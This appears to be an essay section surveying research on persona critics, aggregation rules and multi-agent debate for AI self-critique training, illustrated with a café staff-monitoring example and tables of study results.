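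On questions where a model had already recognised the right action, accuracy fell by up to 10 points when it had to play the role. This figure may overstate the effect, because some of the correct answers in the first condition were probably lucky guesses, which are less likely to be right again under a different prompt.

The models still chose the matching action most of the time in both conditions, so a persona can direct a critic towards a value. But a critic might do slightly better if the developer asked it which objections a labour lawyer would raise instead of telling it to act as one.

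### The same dilemmas in other languages

Changing the language of a prompt might also bring in a different community's outlook. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open models moral dilemmas in six languages. For one set of the dilemmas, they compared the models' verdicts with the majority judgments of annotators working in each language. The models' F1 scores, where 1 is a perfect match, were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

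Changing the language changed the verdicts, but most of the reasoning stayed similar. Farid and colleagues had another model label the ethical theories in explanations by Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate of the 13 models. Utilitarianism was the most common theory in five languages, and duty-based reasoning was in Hindi. The greater emphasis on duty in Hindi did not bring the models' verdicts close to those of Hindi speakers.

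Some of the mismatch may come from weaker language skills, since a model that misunderstands a dilemma will often give a different verdict whatever its values. Writing a prompt in Hindi is also not the same as asking the model to judge as people in India would. But a developer who adds a Hindi-speaking critic still cannot assume that its different verdicts represent Hindi speakers.

### Persona critics and the people they represent

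*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) directly compared persona critics with the people they were supposed to represent. The study had 23 open models rate the politeness of work emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on a five-point scale. Some prompts included a profile that gave one or two of an annotator's gender, age, race and education. Because 971 people had already rated these texts, the study could compare the probabilities a model assigned to the five ratings with the matching group's ratings.

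They measured similarity as

similarity = 1 − distance / 4,

where the distance is the share of probability one would have to move to make the two sets of ratings match, multiplied by the number of points it has to move. A perfect match scores 1, and two sets at opposite ends of the scale score 0.

Four men and four women rated how offensive they found a comment that angrily criticised laws about what women can do with their bodies. The men's ratings were near the middle of the scale, with two at the second point and two at the third. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model received a man's profile, its similarity to the men's ratings rose from 0.76 to 0.91. With a woman's profile, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which only half of the women had chosen, and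 its similarity to the women's ratings rose only from 0.64 to 0.67.

Across all the texts, models without a profile matched White and college-educated annotators best, so the default critic already leaned towards some groups' views. Profiles tended to increase this imbalance by moving the models' ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The shift was strongest for offensiveness ratings, where profiles with two attributes made it worse for minority groups. The average effect was small because gains for some groups offset losses for others.

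The imbalance appeared in models trained to follow instructions, including large ones, but not in their base versions, so Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that instruction training may be a cause.

A model may imitate a utilitarian better than a member of a minority group, because utilitarians have set out their reasoning in books, whereas much of a model's training text about a minority group may come from outsiders. If a developer adds a persona to represent people whom the default critic neglects, the persona could represent them even less well than the default critic does.

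Human judgments can help to correct this. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) treats persona ratings as "potentially informative yet biased proxies for human ratings" and proposes a statistical method that allows for their bias. Cao and colleagues' work suggests also keeping a critic's judgments of separate attributes and learning from a group's own choices how much each attribute should count. Across 17 datasets, learning new weights raised the models' average agreement with reference choices from 66.5% to 72.0%. Those choices did not come from particular communities, so the method has yet to be tested on one.

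### Choosing personas that differ

Even personas that sound very different may give similar verdicts. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) studied the choice of personas in 23 mostly small open models. They wrote 50 unusual personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, and measured how far apart the descriptions were in each model's internal representation. Their measure of diversity for two personas with similarity *r* is 1 − *r*², which is 0.19 when *r* is 0.9 and 0.96 when *r* is 0.2. A similar calculation works for larger groups.

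Three copies of a model then answered questions, read one another's answers and voted after three rounds. Average accuracy was:

| Task | No personas | Three most similar personas | Three most different personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 91.2% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 76.5% | 72.3% | 75.2% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 78.3% | 71.0% | 73.9% |

Both sets of personas lowered accuracy, and the set with the most similar personas lowered it more. But making the descriptions more diverse had almost no effect on how often the three copies disagreed in their first answers. A developer should therefore choose perspectives by testing them, for example by running 20 candidates on a sample of answers and keeping those that reliably produce different objections.

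The personas did less harm in more capable models, so a frontier model might not have this problem. A Zen master persona also has little to add on exam questions, whereas an unusual outlook might help with moral criticism. But a persona critic still has to get the facts right. If playing a labour lawyer makes a small model worse at recalling the law, the objections it adds may be wrong.

### From the critique to the finished assistant

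A perspective prompt is an easy way to raise considerations that the default critique omits, but whether they change the advice depends on the revision. In the café example, the model might keep the plan for secret logging and only add a line about checking local employment law. The labour lawyer's objection would then appear in the answer but barely affect the advice. If the developer gives the persona to the critic but not to the model that revises the answer, that model may revise according to its usual priorities.

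The perspective could also be lost during training. The finished assistant will normally work without the persona prompt, so it has to learn when the lawyer's concerns should take priority by training on the revised answers. None of these experiments trained an assistant on critiques from different personas and then tested whether it kept those personas' priorities.

A developer could test this by training three assistants from the same model on the same requests. The first would use the default critic, the second a critic with a labour-lawyer persona, and the third critiques written by real labour lawyers. Lawyers who did not know which assistant was which would then judge each one's advice on new workplace questions, considering both its recommendations and the laws it mentioned. If the second assistant gave much the same advice as the first, the persona would have had little lasting effect.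 If its advice differed from the first's but was still far from the third's, the persona would have changed the starting point without reproducing the lawyers' perspective.

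## What happens when differing critics are combined into one verdict?

A self-critique loop usually trains on a single revision of each answer, so a developer with several critics has to combine their critiques. Often one revision can satisfy them all. The revised answer to the café owner, for example, can drop the secret logging, suggest a talk with the staff and mention employment law. But one critic may accept logging as long as the staff know about it, while another rejects any logging, and no revision can satisfy both. The developer then needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several judgments into one, and different rules can produce different assistants from the same critics.

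### The same scores and three different revisions

Suppose three critics score three possible revisions from 0 to 10:

| Revision | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the staff's browsing, but tell them | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Block distracting sites | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6.7 |
| Talk to the staff and monitor nothing | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6.3 |

A majority vote selects open logging, which two of the three critics score highest. Averaging the scores selects site blocking. If any critic can veto a revision that it scores below 5, only the talk with the staff remains.

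Averaging lets a strong objection count for more than a weak one, but it relies on all critics using the scale the same way. Site blocking's average would have fallen to 5.3 if Critic 3 had given it 0 instead of 4, and the talk would have won. A model that habitually gives extreme scores therefore has more than an equal share of influence.

A majority vote avoids this problem, but it counts Critic 3's complete rejection of logging the same as a mild preference. Kohli found that giving some critics more votes than others does little about the errors they share.

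A veto lets one critic reject an answer for a flaw the others miss, but it also makes the panel stricter as critics are added. If each critic wrongly vetoes 10% of good answers, independently of the others, a panel of nine rejects 61% of good answers. Vague answers give critics little to object to, so an assistant trained under this rule might learn to say very little.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a moral parliament for people who are unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain before they vote. A panel could give delegates to critics instead of theories. Critic 3 might accept site blocking in return for a stricter answer to another owner who wants to read employees' private messages. Trades like this can let a minority win on the questions it cares about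 most. However, a loop that criticises each request separately gives the delegates nothing to trade. And if one model plays all the delegates, the bargain may reflect that model's standard for a fair compromise.

A developer can also keep several end states by training a separate assistant for each critic or a single assistant that presents the competing views. This preserves the disagreement, but someone still has to decide which assistant a user gets or which views the assistant presents.

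### Consistent critics and an inconsistent panel

So far the critics have only scored finished revisions. A constitutional critic also gives reasons, and combining reasons raises a further difficulty. Suppose the assistant tells the café owner that most cafés log their staff's browsing. Three critics consider whether this misleads, whether an answer that misleads in this way must be revised, and whether to revise this answer:

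| | The answer misleads | Such answers must be revised | Revise this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critic B | Yes | No | No |
| Critic C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each critic is consistent. B thinks the answer contains a harmless exaggeration, and C is strict about misleading answers but believes the claim is true. Yet the panel, by majority, accepts both reasons for a revision and rejects the revision. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

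A developer could have the panel vote only on the reasons and derive the conclusion from those votes. The assistant would then learn to revise such answers, even though two of the three critics would keep them unchanged. If the panel voted only on the conclusion, the answer would stay unchanged, but the panel would have no agreed reason for keeping it. The worst choice would be to base the critique on the majority's reasons and the verdict on the majority's conclusion, because a model trained on both would learn from a critique that contradicts its verdict.

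Adding more critics does not solve the problem. If each critic independently accepts each of the two reasons with probability one half, the dilemma arises in 6 of 64 cases with three critics, or about 9%. With a very large panel the figure approaches 25%, because the two reasons each have majority support about a quarter of the time, but only about a quarter of the critics accept both. Real critics' views are not coin flips, so these percentages show only the direction of the effect.

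The problem isn't limited to majority voting. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that, for connected claims like these, no rule can meet all four of these conditions: accept every combination of consistent critics, treat all critics alike, decide every claim by the same test, and always return a complete and consistent set of judgments. A developer therefore has to give up one of them. A panel that votes only on the reasons gives up the third condition, because it votes on some claims and deduces the others.

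### Overruling a unanimous panel

A panel that pools its critics' reasons separately can fail to prefer one revision to another even when every critic prefers it. This violates a basic condition that economists call weak Pareto.

Suppose two critics compare open logging with no logging, and both put the benefit of logging at 1 point. Critic 1 estimates a 0.9 probability that the staff will resent logging, and 1 point of harm if they do. Critic 2 estimates a 0.1 probability and 9 points of harm. The expected harm is 0.9 points in both cases, which is less than the benefit, so both critics favor logging. But if the developer averages the probabilities and the harms separately, the combined expected harm is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points, and the panel's verdict is against logging.

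Pooling the critics' reasons can be right even when it overturns a conclusion they share. The critics agree only because each disputes half of the other's reasoning, and the economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious. If staff are likely to object and would be badly hurt, each critic is right about one of these points but both reach the wrong conclusion. Pooling their reasons would correct that error, but a vote would not. If both critics are right about the overall risk, however, pooling introduces an error that neither of them made. The developer has to decide whether to trust the critics' reasons or their conclusions more, and the panel cannot settle this without another rule.

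### Who moves in a moral debate

Debate seems to avoid the need to average or count verdicts. Critics read one another's reasons and revise their verdicts until they agree, so a good argument can determine the verdict even if only one critic starts with it. In practice, the result also depends on which models change their verdicts easily and which one goes first.

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was to blame in 1,000 Reddit dilemmas that had sharply divided human commenters. The models could choose from five verdicts, including that nobody was at fault and that everybody was. Each debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

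In some debates, two models answered simultaneously, then saw each other's answers before the next round. GPT and Claude agreed immediately on 66% of dilemmas and later on another 24.5%. GPT changed its opening verdict in only 3.1% of all dilemmas, compared with 28.2% for Claude, so at least 87% of the later agreements must have been on GPT's opening verdict. Against Gemini, GPT changed its verdict in only six of 1,000 dilemmas, which makes the equivalent figure at least 98%. GPT's opening verdict cleared the person who had posted the dilemma in about 80% of cases, compared with just over half for Claude and Gemini. When the models first disagreed and later agreed, they therefore usually settled on the verdict of the model that changed its verdicts least often, which did not necessarily have the best arguments.

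When the models answered in turn, GPT became far more likely to follow Claude's answer. The two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude answered first, but only 40% of the time when GPT did, which was less often than when neither could see the other's answer.

To separate these effects, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model in which the probability of each verdict is proportional to e<sup>score</sup>, where

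score = model's usual preference + effect of the dilemma + *α* × (1 if the model gave this verdict last round) + *γ*<sub>1</sub> × (votes for it in earlier rounds) + *γ*<sub>2</sub> × (votes for it so far this round).

Raising e to the power of *α*, *γ*<sub>1</sub> or *γ*<sub>2</sub> gives the factor by which each influence multiplies the odds of a verdict:

| Model | Its own verdict last round | Each vote in earlier rounds | Each vote so far this round |
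|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

When GPT would otherwise be equally likely to choose either of two verdicts, it chooses the one another model has just voted for in the same round about 90% of the time. Claude does so about 51% of the time. GPT was either the model least likely to change its verdict or the one most likely to follow the others, depending on when it saw their votes.

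The order of speakers therefore implicitly gives some critics more weight than others. In debates among all three models, GPT steered more than 70% of dilemmas towards clearing the poster when it spoke first and Claude spoke last. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. A developer who kept the same order throughout training would teach the assistant the bias that order introduces.

When the prompt made agreement as important as a correct verdict, all three models changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often, and GPT remained the least flexible. In debates that ended in agreement, the values the two models cited became 30% to 60% more similar. The models may have persuaded each other, or adjusted their reasons to fit a verdict they had already adopted.

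Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once, with older models that do not reason at length before they answer. Their figures for GPT and Claude may not hold for newer versions. A developer would have to measure the same tendencies in any new panel, ideally by running each debate in every order.

### Groups that drift beyond their members

Debate can also move a panel to a position that none of its members held at the start. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) put copies of a single model in groups of two or three. The copies discussed moral dilemmas for six rounds, rating on a 7-point scale how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good, and then each reflected privately. The researchers compared their ratings with those of the same model working alone, and repeated the experiment with six models.

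In dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, groups found the harm more acceptable. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high. All six models shifted in this direction, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas about harming someone indirectly, such as by flipping a switch.

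Averaging the views of identical critics would preserve any leaning they share. In a study by Keshmirian and colleagues, however, discussing moral dilemmas together made models from several companies more utilitarian. Mixing those companies' models might therefore not cancel the shift, though the study did not test mixed groups. Human groups also become more utilitarian when they discuss such dilemmas, so the shift alone does not show that the models reasoned badly.

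The cause of the shift is unclear. In humans, it seems to come from greater attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues report that the models instead became more impartial or less attached to moral rules, in varying combinations. On a separate questionnaire, five of the six models became more accepting of harm as a means to an end. But the published estimates for impartial concern are negative for most of the models, which contradicts the paper's claim that it increased overall.

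### Whether mixed families improve debate

A panel of different models might drift less or catch more mistakes. Most tests of this use exam questions, mathematics or programming, where researchers can check the answers.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, first tested five debate methods in which all the debaters used the same model. None of the methods beat a single model that reasoned step by step in more than 20% of 36 comparisons. The researchers then tried a simple change they call Heter-MAD. Each time a debater has to speak, the program picks either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B at random. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was:

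| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

The mixed teams did 2.7% to 8.2% better than the average of the two single-model teams, and three of the four mixed teams also beat the better of the two. This is the best evidence here that debate can make use of differences between model families. The gains came mostly from questions that only one of the single-model teams had answered correctly, and mixing helped little on questions that both had got wrong.

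The mixed teams look less impressive against a stronger baseline. Zhang and colleagues compare them with the average score of the two models reasoning alone, which is 72.5%. But the nine published scores for GPT-4o-mini alone average 77.0%, slightly higher than any mixed team's average. A developer who knew which model was better could have used it once per question instead of running a debate.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) reached a more negative conclusion in *M3MAD-Bench*. They built teams of three from small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested three debate methods on text questions and on questions with images. The mixed team beat the best single-model team in one of the six average scores, tied with it in another, and fell between the best and worst single-model teams in the other four.

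Much of this conflict comes from the baseline. Li and colleagues compare mixed teams with the best single-model team, whereas Heter-MAD's headline gains are over the average one. For the text questions, that average can be calculated from the scores Li and colleagues publish for each model. Compared with it, their mixed teams also gained, by roughly 4 to 6.5 percentage points depending on the method. These figures are rough because some scores differ between the two parts of the paper.

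The results also depend on the tasks and the models' strengths. In the Society of Minds debates, Llama's team was 10 points better on a test of general knowledge and GPT-4o-mini's team was 18 points better on mathematics, so each model could contribute to a mixed team. In the standard debate in *M3MAD-Bench*, InternLM's team was the best, or within about a point of the best, on all three text tests, so the other models could add less. On the questions with images, the team built on one weak model scored only about 29%, while the mixed team scored 62%, almost as high as the best team. Mixing again did more to protect against a bad choice of model than to improve on a good one.

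Debate also did little to correct mistakes that the debaters shared. Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand and found that in 65, the debaters had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, a debater had given the right answer, but it was not selected in the final step.

A panel of critics judging moral questions has no answer key, so nobody can measure a 5-point gain in its accuracy. The lesson most likely to carry over is that adding a second model family helps when it detects something the first one misses and the rule for combining verdicts keeps that observation.

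### Combining during reflection or after it

A developer can combine the critics at every revision, as debate does, or let each critic complete its own loop and then compare the results. The two methods would be equivalent if reflection moved every starting point in proportion, but they can differ when reflection can settle at more than one stable endpoint.

Suppose that answers are scored for caution, and that repeated critique moves any answer below 5 to 2, where the assistant helps, and any answer above 5 to 8, where it refuses. Three critics start at 4, 4 and 9. If the developer averages these scores first, the loop starts at 5.7 and ends at 8. If each critic runs separately, the loops end at 2, 2 and 8. The majority then favours helping, and the developer can see that the result depends on the starting point, which the combined loop does not show.

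Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, made a similar comparison on questions with known answers. Ten copies of a small model answered hard mathematics and science questions, revised twice and then voted. Each copy either read the other nine copies' reasoning before revising, as in a debate, or revised alone. Revising alone was more accurate in all six combinations of three models and two question sets, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance.

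Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% on the science and logic questions when its copies revised their answers separately and 60.7% when they debated, yet the copies agreed more after debate (90% against 82%). At least one debater gave the right answer on 74% of the questions, so the right answer often lost the vote. On the mathematics questions, the same model did better after reading solutions to unrelated problems (63.2%) than after reading its peers' solutions to the same problem (58.8%). Debate also used two to three times as many tokens as separate revision.

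These teams consisted of identical small models without assigned roles, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a panel of strong, differing critics would behave. Conformity was even higher in a preliminary test with a larger Qwen model, which doesn't support the idea that size alone reduces it.

In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how much results vary between runs on tasks without a single right answer. Five copies of a model debated requests for scientific ideas, essays, inventive solutions and other creative writing, and the researchers repeated each debate from the beginning. They scored variety by estimating the number of distinct answers in each set of five, from 1 (all identical) to 5 (all completely different).

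Qwen3-8B's scientific ideas scored 2.47 for variety after debate, compared with 2.58 when the model picked the best of five independently written answers. Across four models from three families and four kinds of task, variety was lower after debate than after picking the best answer in 15 of 16 comparisons and equal in the other. Most of the differences were small, but they grew as debates got longer. After five rounds, the variety score for Qwen's ideas had fallen to 2.38.

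Giving the debaters different professional personas made their first answers more varied, but the variety then shrank at about the same rate. Nguyen and colleagues had more success when they assigned each debater a lasting way of thinking, such as analogy or critical examination, and showed it only the two answers least like its own. Variety in the scientific ideas rose to 3.04. This suggests that a panel can keep more of its variety during debate if the developer limits which answers each debater sees. However, the main experiments used copies of one model in each debate, so they do not show how quickly critics from different model families would converge.

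This loss can also mislead a developer who runs a swap test, because debate may move both panels towards the same few answers without resolving their critics' differences.

Debate also has benefits. In the creative tasks, it raised the rated quality of Qwen's scientific ideas from 67.2 to 74.0 out of 100, compared with selection alone. Critics can also add to one another's lists of faults, as Claude and GPT-5.4 did in Song's experiment. It would be reasonable to let critics share facts and possible faults early, but to record each critic's verdict on questions of value before it sees the others'. The developer could then run separate loops on a sample of requests. If the loops' final responses agree, combining the critics at every revision is probably safe for requests of that kind. If they differ, the developer knows which disagreements the combined loop would hide.

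### Who chooses the panel and the rule?

Even for a well-designed panel, someone has to choose in advance the members, their weights and the rule for combining their verdicts, and these choices are part of the starting point. The objection that a human sample only replaces one chosen starting point with another therefore applies to panels too.

Letting the panel choose its own rule does not help. In the café example, suppose each critic judges a rule by the revision it would produce. Majority voting leads to open logging, averaging to site blocking, and the veto to the talk with the staff, so the critics would give the three rules the same scores they gave those revisions. Whichever rule the panel used to choose among the three would therefore win. Letting members set one another's weights, as in EigenBench, fails similarly because the original membership determines who gets a high weight.

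Adding another level does not end this regress, but some starting points are still better than others. A developer can publish the panel's members, their weights and the rule for combining their verdicts, and outsiders can object to these choices, as they can with a sample of people.

If the developer keeps each critic's separate verdicts, a program can also apply several rules for combining them without asking the critics again. Suppose a majority vote, an average and a veto select the same revision for 900 of 1,000 requests. The choice among these rules then matters only for the other 100, and those are the requests to send to people who disagree, or to answer by setting out more than one view. The developer can repeat the comparison after removing a critic or adding one from outside the usual range. Testing different speaking orders takes more work, because the critics have to debate again.

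These tests still cannot reveal an oversight that all the critics share. But if the list of panel members were published, a café worker could ask why no one on the panel had considered the staff's privacy.
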